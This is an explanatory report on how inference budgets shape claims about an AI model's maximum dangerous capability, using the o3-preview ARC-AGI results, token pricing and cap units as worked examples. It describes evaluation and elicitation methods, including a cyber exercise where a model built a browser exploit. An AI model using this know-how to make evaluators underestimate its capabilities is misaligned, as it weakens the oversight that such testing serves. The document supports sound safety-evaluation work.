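# How large an inference budget should a test of an AI model's maximum capability allow?

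## What a capability ceiling claim says and why it needs a budget

Developers of advanced AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into protected computer networks. Several large developers have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must add extra safeguards. When a model's results fall short of a threshold, the developer may conclude that the model does not need those safeguards. That conclusion rests on a ceiling claim, which is a claim that the model cannot exceed a given level of capability, either at any budget or up to a named one. The budget is the computation the model may use while it works on the test. Many models score higher with a larger budget, so a ceiling claim depends on how much computation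 the tester allowed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, contains conclusions of this kind. OpenAI's framework has a High level and a Critical level above it. OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity but below High in AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to do AI research. In biology, Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all four current tests of expert-level design skill, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical there. But OpenAI also wrote that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", and that longer attempts by the model could reveal greater capabilities.

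A lower bound can establish that a model is above a threshold, but establishing that it is below one takes further evidence. OpenAI had to make a decision before release, and four missed marks are a sensible ground for "probably not Critical". But concluding that the model cannot reach those marks because it did not reach them in testing requires an assumption about budgets. The classification has real stakes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated a successor model High for self-improvement in November and kept its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, below that level. These are different models, so the November rating does not prove the September one wrong.

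### Tokens, budgets and caps

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words ("unlocked" might be two tokens, "unlock" and "ed"), and providers measure its use by counting them. When a tester asks a model to break into a practice server, the model uses tokens to read the server's replies, reason about them and type commands. Processing those tokens takes inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Researchers also call this test-time compute.

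The inference budget is the amount of inference compute the tester makes available for the task. A tester can state it in tokens (10 million), money ($50), arithmetic operations or time (five hours). The cap is the maximum budget the test allows before it stops the model. A run is one continuous attempt at the task, and each fresh start counts as a new run.

Testers cap inference budgets because testing is expensive. *Optimal stopping* (2026), by staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from the leading developers, describes evaluations that need hundreds of millions of tokens, with less time between releases to run them. The limits vary between tests. One of OpenAI's five self-improvement tests gave Astra five hours and a single graphics processor to improve a small language model; the full version of that test allows ten hours. In a cybersecurity exercise,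 by contrast, OpenAI's experts let Astra work on a well-defended web browser with up to 64 subordinate agents. Its first working attack came after 29 hours, against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A 24-hour cap would have ended the exercise before Astra had a working attack, and testers would have missed this capability. The comparison does not show that five hours was too short for the self-improvement test, because the two tasks are very different and a tight limit is part of the point when the task is to train a model efficiently.

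Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, fine-tuning (a little extra training) and inference compute. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include giving the model a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Many of these techniques use up inference budget. For example, five copies in a debate use roughly five times the tokens of one copy working alone.

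A plot of a model's score against the inference budget is a score-budget curve. Suppose the model breaks into 30 of 100 practice servers with 1 million tokens for each, 45 with 10 million and still 45 with 100 million. The curve rises and then goes flat, and the flat part, where more budget no longer raises the score, is a plateau. Real curves are rarely so clean, so a tester needs a rule for what counts as flat. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, compared the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

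growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Anything under 1 point counted as a plateau, so the score may still have risen slightly, by less than 0.3 points, over the last doubling of tokens.

### One long run or many separate ones

A tester with 10 million tokens for a task can put them all into one run. The model then has room to explore, notice its mistakes and build on what it has found. This is serial spending. Parallel spending divides the same tokens among separate runs, say ten of 1 million each, in the hope that one of them succeeds. If each run has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds is

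1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

so a model that solves a task one time in a hundred has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred runs.

Whether it is better to use a fixed number of tokens on one long run or several shorter ones depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole total with ten runs that used a tenth each. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, the split raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the models worked on by writing and running code, the split raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with it. Adding more runs doesn't help if each is too short to make progress. Ten runs began to outperform one at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and at 9 to 10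 million on FrontierMath.

When a model makes parallel attempts, a person or program has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. McFadyen and colleagues assumed this was possible when they counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated attempts, a small open model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems in 100 attempts, and to 98.44% in 10,000. Most of that gain was out of reach without an automatic checker. Two common ways of choosing an answer, taking the most frequent one and having a second model grade the candidates, stopped improving after roughly 100 attempts.

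The gap has persisted. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), switching to a 14-billion-parameter model raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts by 2.80 percentage points. The accuracy of the selected answer rose by 0.58 points, which is within the noise.

The same number of tokens can be much more useful for cyberattacks than for dangerous work in biology, because exploits are easier to test. An attacker with a thousand candidate exploits can run them and see which one works. Someone with a thousand candidate laboratory protocols has to try each at the bench, and may never learn why most of them failed.

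### Three statements that sound alike

Suppose a model scores 55% on a test with a cap of 8 million tokens per task. A report might then contain any of these statements:

- The model scored 55% at 8 million tokens. (An observed score.)
- The model cannot exceed 55% at 8 million tokens. (A budget-relative ceiling.)
- The model cannot exceed 55% at any budget. (An absolute ceiling.)

To report an observed score, a tester needs only the runs and a record of how they were done. The score is a lower bound, since anyone with the same budget and set-up should do about as well and might do better. But a lucky run can make it too high, so McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only when at least two runs solved it. A score can also be too high if the model saw the test material in training. Astra got full marks on one test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but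 OpenAI suspects that it had seen some of those flaws in training, because in one task it failed with the flaw it was given, then recalled another and used that.

A budget-relative ceiling needs much more evidence, because it covers every way of spending the 8 million tokens, including prompts and tools that nobody has tried. No tester can run them all, but a tester can make serious attempts to beat the score at the same budget and report that those attempts failed. The Humanity's Last Exam result shows why such attempts are needed. At a total of 5 million tokens per question, 41.7% looked like what the models could do, but splitting the same total across ten separate runs gave 60.6%.

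Refusals can also put a model's score below its ceiling, and OpenAI does correct for them. Astra scored 63.33% on a test of hands-on biological knowledge. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, its score rose to 90%, above the expert mark of 80%. This is the right approach, because an estimate of a ceiling should assume the model would have succeeded wherever a failure might have a cause other than inability.

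The share of runs that hit the cap limits how much a higher cap could raise the score. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each submission was correct. Of those runs, 65.8% ended in a correct solution, 21.0% ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 13.2% ended because the model ran out of tokens. A higher cap could have changed the outcome only for the 13.2%. So if the rest of the set-up stayed the same, those runs could have reached at most 79.0% (65.8% + 13.2%) at any budget.

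A plateau is necessary but not sufficient evidence for an absolute ceiling. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a curve can also go flat because of a limit on the number of steps, a timeout or poor handling of long texts. Their flattest benchmark was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. That plateau was not an absolute ceiling, because dividing the tokens among ten runs and keeping the best answer raised the average on a pass-or-fail version of the score from 0.501 to 0.784. The plateau may still be a fair picture of ordinary use, since a patient who cannot tell which of ten answers is best would get little of that gain.

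Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, suggests that a model trained on reasoning of at most 100,000 tokens per task might not benefit from longer serial reasoning. Tillman thinks this was true of early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Some recent models keep improving well beyond the number of tokens they used in training. For many of these, Tillman expects either no absolute ceiling or one at a thousand to a million times the training amount, though outsiders seldom know that amount.

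An absolute ceiling hardly makes sense if a test allows unlimited parallel runs and has a perfect checker. A model normally draws each token at random from a range of possibilities, so any answer that is possible, however improbable, will turn up eventually. But that could take longer than the age of the universe, and no safety decision should depend on it. This seems to me a good reason to name a budget in ceiling claims instead of writing "at any budget".

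### Why a rising curve needs somebody's budget

If the curve is still rising at the cap, the tester has only an observed score. The rise is evidence against an absolute ceiling, but it doesn't show whether a better set-up would have done more with the same tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester with a cap of 10 million would have recorded no completions, and would have been wrong to conclude that no model could complete the attack.

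A simple formula makes the difficulty clearer. Over some range, many score-budget curves look roughly like a straight line when each step along the horizontal axis is a doubling of the budget:

score = *a* + *b* log₂(budget)

Here *a* is the score at one unit of budget and *b* is the number of points that each doubling adds. With a unit of 1 million tokens, *a* = 40 and *b* = 5, the model scores 40% at 1 million tokens, 45% at 2 million, 50% at 4 million and 55% at the cap of 8 million. If the capability threshold is 70%, the tester may well write that the model falls short of it, although three more doublings, to 64 million tokens, would raise the score to 70%.

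Nothing in the formula marks a highest score. For any threshold *T*, however high, there is a budget that reaches it:

budget = 2^((*T* − *a*) / *b*)

A score cannot exceed 100%, so the line has to bend somewhere, in this example by about 4.1 billion tokens. The results up to 8 million tokens don't show where. They can be used to estimate the slope *b*, but the budget needed to reach the threshold is very sensitive to that estimate. If the slope beyond the cap were 2.5 points per doubling instead of 5, the last 15 points would take six doublings, and the model would reach the threshold at 512 million tokens instead of 64 million.

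At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the test's cap comes to $40 per task, and the two estimates for reaching the threshold come to $320 and $2,560. Whether the model counts as "below the threshold" therefore depends on the user's budget. That budget can't be read off the curve, so a tester who wants a ceiling has to base the cap on what a reference actor would spend. This actor is either an attacker or a deployer, meaning anyone who runs the model for their own purposes, including its developer. AISI notes that malicious actors differ widely in technical skill, expertise and access to computing power. A government may easily afford a budget that a lone hobbyist could not. In 2024, OpenAI's o3 had already received two verdicts at two budgets on the ARC-AGI puzzle test.

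The unit of the cap also matters. When token prices fall, a cap in dollars buys more tokens each year, while a fixed cap in tokens costs an attacker less each year. To make a ceiling claim usable, the tester therefore has to specify whose spending sets the cap and choose a unit to state it in, since the score alone doesn't show either.

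## How two budgets gave two verdicts on o3 in the ARC-AGI test

In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that uses puzzles to test AI systems, evaluated an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the model scored 75.7% on a small budget and 87.5% on one about 172 times larger. The foundation had set a prize target of 85%, so o3 reached that level only on the larger budget.

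### The puzzles, the target and the limit

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to draw lines between blue squares and then recolour in blue every rectangle that a line crosses. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old rules should not help much. People find the tasks easy, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average human time at about 30 seconds.

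*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) divides the 1,000 tasks into 400 easy public tasks for training, 400 harder public tasks, 100 semi-private tasks and 100 private tasks. The semi-private tasks are unpublished, but they could leak because the foundation sends them to companies' servers when it tests commercial models. The foundation keeps the private tasks for its prize contest.

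In 2024 that contest offered $600,000 to the first team to score 85% on the private tasks. Winners had to publish their code, and entries had to run offline on a single graphics processor in under 12 hours, which came to about $10 of computing. The foundation also kept a public leaderboard with no prize, where entrants could use commercial models and spend up to $10,000.

ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explains that the foundation set these limits because a brute-force search through possible programs could solve the puzzles if compute were unlimited, and because it wanted researchers to work on efficiency. The foundation also offered to refund up to $2,500 of the cost of verifying a high score, and hoped that the gap between $2,500 and $10,000 would encourage entrants to economise. These are good reasons to cap spending in a contest, but they are unrelated to how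 much a determined user would pay for a correct answer, which is what matters for a claim about maximum capability. The 85% line was also only a prize target. The puzzles are harmless, and no safety decision depended on the result.

Chollet and colleagues concluded from the contest that a method that searches for answers can always score higher with more compute, so they would give a score only to "the combination of an approach plus a compute budget". OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, scored 5% on the semi-private tasks when it answered directly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, scored 43% with the same model by having it write thousands of candidate programs per task and keeping the ones that did best on the example grids. Chollet and colleagues estimated that this approach would reach 85% with about 100 million programs per task, which would cost several million dollars for 100 tasks.

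### Six samples and 1,024 samples

At OpenAI's direction, the foundation tested o3 with 6 separate attempts, or samples, per task and again with 1,024. ARC Prize later called this version o3-preview, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 100 semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens used on them | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
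| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score on 400 public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |

On the semi-private tasks, both tests used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger budget allowed more attempts rather than longer ones. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that o3 produced about 43 million words per task at the larger budget, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The rules allow two answers per puzzle, so the system had to choose among its attempts. Chollet could only speculate about how o3 worked, but supposed that a second model judged the candidate lines of reasoning.

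The average gain from each doubling of the budget was small:

gain per doubling = (87.5 − 75.7) / log₂(172) ≈ 11.8 / 7.4 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

If the score rose by the same amount with each doubling of the number of samples, o3-preview would have scored about 82% at 100 samples per task and reached 85% at about 350. A tester who stopped at 100 samples would have used 17 times the smaller budget and still reported that the model fell short of 85%.

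However, the two scores don't show whether o3 was still improving at 1,024 samples. It might have reached 87.5% at 200 samples and gained nothing after that. The plateau rule of McFadyen and colleagues needs a score at half the cap, here 512 samples, and ARC Prize didn't publish one. ARC Prize rightly concluded only that more compute improved performance "at least up to this level".

Even with 1,024 samples per task, o3-preview failed about 9% of the public tasks, including the one with the blue squares. ARC Prize described these failed tasks as straightforward for people. More samples might have solved some of them, but a larger budget would not necessarily have solved them all.

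OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks, which may have raised both scores, and ARC Prize had no untrained version to compare it with. This training can't by itself explain the gap between the scores, since both came from the same model. The score of 87.5% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so the larger-budget test could easily have scored below 85% on a fresh set of equally hard tasks. The 85% target applied to the private tasks in any case, and ARC Prize had already found signs that its task sets were not equally difficult.

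If the scores are taken at face value, neither test met both the target score and the $10,000 cost limit. The 6-sample test cost about $2,000 by the foundation's first estimate and took first place on the public leaderboard, but it missed the target by 9.3 points. The 1,024-sample test exceeded the target but cost about $340,000 at the same price per token.

OpenAI could not have won the prize with either result. The contest had closed in November, it barred models that needed the internet, and OpenAI had not published o3's code. Even the 6-sample test used about 200 times as much computing as a contest entry was allowed.

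The choice between these two budgets affected whether o3-preview met a target only if the target was between 75.7% and 87.5%. At both budgets, o3-preview beat 53.6%, the best score on the public leaderboard's semi-private tasks before o3, but fell short of 95%.

ARC Prize also said in its write-up, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." If this means that no amount of compute would be enough, it is hard to reconcile with the foundation's own estimate that Greenblatt's method, which used the closely related GPT-4o, could reach 85% for several million dollars. The claim is much more plausible if it refers to ordinary budgets. Stating a budget would have made clear which ARC Prize meant.

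### The same tokens at three prices

The leaderboard's limit was in dollars, but o3-preview was not on sale, so its tokens had no market price. ARC Prize has priced them in three ways.

Willison, a software developer, recorded the original cost for the public tasks in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* as $6,677 with 6 samples per task. That test used 111 million tokens, at about $60 per million. ARC Prize did not give a cost for 1,024 samples, so Willison multiplied the $6,677 by 172 to get a rough estimate of $1.15 million. But ARC Prize's table shows that the larger test used only 86 times as many tokens on the public tasks, which would cost about $570,000 at the same price per token.

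In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, an older and more expensive OpenAI model, which was about $600 per million tokens. At that price, the 335,000 tokens used per task in the 6-sample test would cost about $200, which matches the figure ARC Prize (2025) listed that month. Two later posts by Willison together imply the same token price. In May, Willison (2025) put o1-pro at 15 times the price of the released o3, and in June Willison (2025) gave o3's price before a cut as $40 per million output tokens.

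In December 2025 ARC Prize changed the price again, this time to the $80 per million that OpenAI charged for o3-pro. The costs for the 100 semi-private tasks come out as follows:

| Price used | Per million tokens | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 estimate | about $60 | about $2,000 | about $340,000 |
| March 2025, o1-pro | about $600 | about $20,000 | about $3.4 million |
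| December 2025, o3-pro | $80 | $2,680 | $456,000 |

At $600, the 6-sample test exceeds the $10,000 limit. On a strict reading of the rules, o3-preview's score would have become ineligible for the leaderboard in March 2025 and eligible again in December, even though the model, the answers and the number of tokens hadn't changed. ARC Prize doesn't seem to have applied the rule that way. In April 2025, when its own prices implied a cost of $20,000, it still described the score as eligible.

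The 6-sample test stays within the $10,000 limit at any price below about $300 per million tokens, while the 1,024-sample test does so only below about $1.75. The repricing therefore changed whether the 6-sample test met the limit, but the 1,024-sample test was far over it at all three prices.

Exceeding the $10,000 limit wouldn't have shown that o3-preview needed more than that to do well. At $600 per million tokens, $10,000 would still have paid for about three samples per task. Nobody published a score for three samples, but if the gain of 1.6 points per doubling also held below six samples, the score would have been about 74%, still far above the previous best.

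Estimates for the larger test varied even more. Tom's Guide reported a revision from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the benchmark's harder successor, gave $20,000, and ARC Prize's current figure is $4,560. ARC Prize also seems not to have updated one row of its table in the last revision. That row still lists the 6-sample test on the public tasks at $66,772, or about $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million tokens, that test would cost $8,880.

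ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per task. The 6-sample test cost about four times that much per task at the first price, 40 times at the second and five times at the third. In a later study, the foundation also counted the fees it had paid participants for turning up, and put the human cost at $17 per task.

### The released model and the fall in cost

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its scores on the semi-private tasks as 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that it was a smaller model. OpenAI had also tuned it for chat, had not trained it directly on ARC tasks, and did not offer as much inference compute as o3-preview had used. Budget alone therefore can't explain the drop. Still, anyone who judged OpenAI's capabilities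 by the public o3 would have underestimated them, because the company had shown better results four months earlier.

At the high setting, the released o3 often timed out and returned answers for only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the result off the leaderboard because the tasks o3 answered tended to be the easier ones. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given a score of about 30%, lower than at the low setting despite the larger budget.

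The cost of a high score then fell quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2025. OpenAI put the cost at roughly 390 times less than o3-preview's. The comparison appears to use ARC Prize's newest price for the 1,024-sample test, since $4,560 divided by 390 is about $11.70 per task. The same calculation gives a fall of about 2,900 times with the March 2025 price for o3-preview, and about 290 times with the original price. The fall was very large at any of these prices, but its exact size is uncertain because OpenAI never sold o3-preview and its price had to be estimated.

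At $11.70 per task, 100 tasks cost $1,170, so within a year a different model had passed 85% for well under the $10,000 limit. The cost fell much further in 2026. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.0% for $0.67 per task at its lowest setting. That score is slightly above o3-preview's best, and the cost is about $67 in total instead of $456,000, which is also less than the foundation paid people.

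Opus 4.8 also has a flatter score-budget curve. It scored 92.0% at $1.04 per task on the high setting and 92.5% at $2.33 on the maximum setting, so more than doubling the spending added half a point, equivalent to half a task out of 100. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off like this as models reason for longer.

Some of this progress may be specific to the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, have trained newer models on large numbers of similar tasks. Its main evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A model trained on many similar tasks needs less search to find an answer. So the fall in cost on ARC-AGI-1 is probably a poor guide to how fast costs fall on tasks that developers have not trained for.

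Scores also rose on the benchmark's successor, ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. In March 2025, ARC Prize estimated that o3-preview would score about 4% on it with the smaller budget and perhaps 15–20% at thousands of dollars per task. By December 2025, the best contest entry had reached 24% (ARC Prize, 2025). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a year later four teams passed 85% on the private tasks with open-source systems that run offline. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. ARC Prize had valued a similar allowance at about $50 in 2025.

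In the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, the model has to work out the rules of simple games by playing them. Scores have depended more on the set-up than on the amount spent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of connecting the model to the games. When Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%, for about $26,000. When the software also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, the model scored 99.9% for about $19,000. With notes alone, the most expensive setting used no extended reasoning, cost nearly $50,000 and scored 35.2%. All twelve Astra results cost more than $17,000. The leaderboard's notes still restrict it to systems that cost less than $10,000, but ARC Prize said it would report results from both set-ups there.

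## Dollars, tokens, computation or time as the unit of the cap

When ARC Prize repriced o3-preview's tokens, the cost of the same 6-sample test rose tenfold and later fell most of the way back. A cap in tokens would have avoided that confusion. But tokens have their own problems as a unit, and so do the other options, arithmetic operations and elapsed time.

### What each unit counts

A token cap limits how much text the model reads and writes. Testing software can count tokens automatically, and the count doesn't depend on prices. But the amount of text and work per token varies between models. Developers divide text differently, so the same page might be 600 tokens for one model and 700 for another, and large models usually do more arithmetic per token than small ones. Prices per token vary far more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices since 2020, found list prices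 from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens. At those prices, reading 10 million tokens could cost 10 cents or $1,500.

Some models also need many more tokens than others to do the same work. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One group needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while a second group, trained with about ten times as much computation, needed 111,300. A cap of 500,000 tokens would be generous for the second group but too low for the first to reach that score.

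Re-read text makes token totals hard to compare. An agent that works in steps normally sends the whole transcript back to the model at every step. Suppose it takes 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The new text comes to only 100,000 tokens, but the total that the model reads is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000

A cap of 5 million tokens stops this agent just before its hundredth step if the tester counts re-read text, but allows 5,000 steps if the tester counts only new text. Providers often store their calculations for text that the model has already read and charge less when the model re-reads it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the discounted price at roughly a tenth of the normal one. Even at that discount, re-read text made up a significant part of the cost of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs.

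A dollar cap depends on whose prices the tester uses and which expenses count. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), which compared AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, capped most runs at $2.10. For models from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, it averaged the prices of three providers. It treated the command line and Python as free, and left out the cost of servers and analysts' time. On 39 hacking challenges, with three runs at each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $42 in total and made about 21 tool calls per run, while the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash cost $49 and made about 145. The dollar cap fairly compares what the two models offer a buyer, but it would mislead someone who assumed that both had received the same amount of computation.

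Arithmetic operations come closer to the physical work. A common approximation for generating text is

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the active ones are those it uses for a given token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, so 10 million tokens take about 10¹⁷ operations. Using the total number of parameters would overestimate this by a factor of 23. Outsiders know neither number for most closed models, so they can't check a cap stated in operations. The approximation also leaves out the time chips spend moving data in and out of memory, which often limits how fast a model generates text.

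Elapsed time is easy to measure, and it matters to an attacker who must finish before a defender fixes a flaw. But it is a poor measure of compute because many copies of a model can work at once. o3-preview used about 170 times as many tokens in its larger ARC-AGI test as in its smaller one, but took only about 11 times as long per task. GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours for its first browser attack, which could be anywhere from 29 to nearly 1,900 agent-hours, depending on how many of its 64 possible subordinate agents were working.

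### The cap and the amount used

Whatever the unit, a run may use much less than the cap allows. GPT-5.5 used an average of $0.36 per run on the hacking challenges, about a sixth of its $2.10 cap. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs and used $1.64 altogether, about 1.4 cents per run. Kassianik and colleagues rightly attribute its 0% score to refusals rather than a lack of ability. A report that gave only the score and the cap would make it look as though the model had tried hard and failed.

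The opposite problem occurs when most runs hit the cap. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested a small open model on school mathematics problems and changed only the number of tokens it could write. With a cap of 256 tokens, the model scored 51.55%, and the cap cut off 59.2% of its answers. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%, and the cap cut off 0.2%. Verma recommends reporting the cap along with the actual lengths of the answers, the share that hit the cap and the rules for stopping. With this information, a reader can tell whether the cap or the model limited the score.

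Estimates of an attack's cost should use the amount consumed, since an attacker doesn't pay for unused budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a cap of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and every run cost less than $60. With $1 million, an attacker could pay for about 100,000 runs at the average cost, but only about 17,000 at $60 each.

### What different people pay for the same tokens

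A customer without a special contract pays the list price. Large customers may negotiate discounts, which outsiders seldom see. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers. Its customers pay posted prices, so the data don't include the rates in private contracts.

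Someone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights pays for chips and electricity instead. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that, at the scale of today's leading models, inference could cost a thief more than it cost to train the stolen model. For open models, Gundlach and colleagues expect competition to keep prices close to the cost of the hardware, because anyone can offer the same model. The lowest market price is therefore a reasonable first estimate of the cost of running such a model.

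The developer doesn't pay its own profit margin, so each dollar buys it more tokens than it buys a customer. But chips it uses for its own projects can't serve paying customers, and when demand is high, the lost sales may cost it more than the electricity.

For anyone who runs the model on their own or rented chips, the cost per token also depends on how busy the chips are. Suppose a rented server costs $36 an hour. It writes 4,000 tokens a second when it handles many runs at once, but only 100 a second with a single run. Suppose also that the list price is $10 per million tokens and that the developer can operate the same server for $18 an hour. A budget of $100,000 then buys:

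| Who pays | Price per million tokens | Tokens for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer at list price | $10 | 10 billion |
| Holder of the weights, many runs at once | $2.50 | 40 billion |
| Holder of the weights, one run at a time | $100 | 1 billion |
| Developer, many runs at once | $1.25 | 80 billion |

These prices are made up, but an idle server does raise the cost per token. A person with downloaded weights gets cheap tokens only by keeping the hardware busy, so the saving is largest for attacks that benefit from many parallel attempts. For one long run, paying the list price might be cheaper. Someone using a stolen computing account pays nothing for tokens.

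### How fast the price of a given ability falls

Researchers agree that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly, but their estimates differ widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, followed the cheapest model that could match an older model's score on each of six benchmarks. The price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score, and by a factor of 40 for GPT-4's level on graduate science questions. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The fastest falls came in the last year of that period, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

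| | What the estimate tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a fixed score | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole test at a fixed score | 5 to 10 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running a set of benchmarks at a fixed score | 73 times (median) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price per token at fixed capability and speed | about 3.4 times |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit. A newer model may cost less per token but use more tokens, so a fall in the token price can overstate the saving. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the token price by the number of tokens used. Zhang and colleagues get a lower figure partly because they estimate prices across the whole market, weighted by use, while the other researchers look mainly at the cheapest models that reach a given score. For a safety assessment, the cheapest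 models matter more because an attacker can choose among them.

The estimates also vary within each study. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold for the lowest. For fixing software bugs, they had too little data to rule out that the price had not fallen at all. Giving more weight to the more precise trends raised Ruiloba Portilla's estimate from 73-fold a year to 32,000-fold. Most of that increase came from the comparison that included OpenAI's expensive o1, and leaving that comparison out brought the estimate down to 27-fold.

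A rate of five to ten times a year is probably the best default, because it accounts for the number of tokens and depends less on one expensive model. But the data cover only April 2024 to November 2025 and come mostly from exam questions rather than long agent tasks.

Almost all of the fall in these figures came from new models that offered more ability per dollar, rather than from price cuts to existing models. Zhang and colleagues found that list prices changed in only 3.5% of the weeks in which a model was on sale. Weighted by use, the prices of models already on the market rose by about 11% a year.

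This affects how long a ceiling claim stays true. "This model cannot reach 70% for $100,000" could remain true at list price for a year, even if a newer model reaches 70% for $10,000 to $20,000 in that time and makes "Nobody can reach 70% for $100,000" false. A claim about an open-weight model can also become outdated as hardware improves, since Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that chips of the same performance get about 30% cheaper each year.

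The cost of getting the best available result has been rising. On the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of a record score grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. This can happen even when the price of inference falls. If the price falls tenfold but the next record takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Evidence from longer tasks is weaker. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a chart from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. At its most economical, o3 cost $40 for each hour that the task would take a person. At the limit of its ability, on tasks of about an hour and a half that it completed half the time, it cost $350 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. But METR appears to have used estimated prices for OpenAI's models, and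 the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller in a similar METR chart that counted tokens instead of dollars. Ord considers the evidence that costs per hour are rising moderate, which seems fair given so few models.

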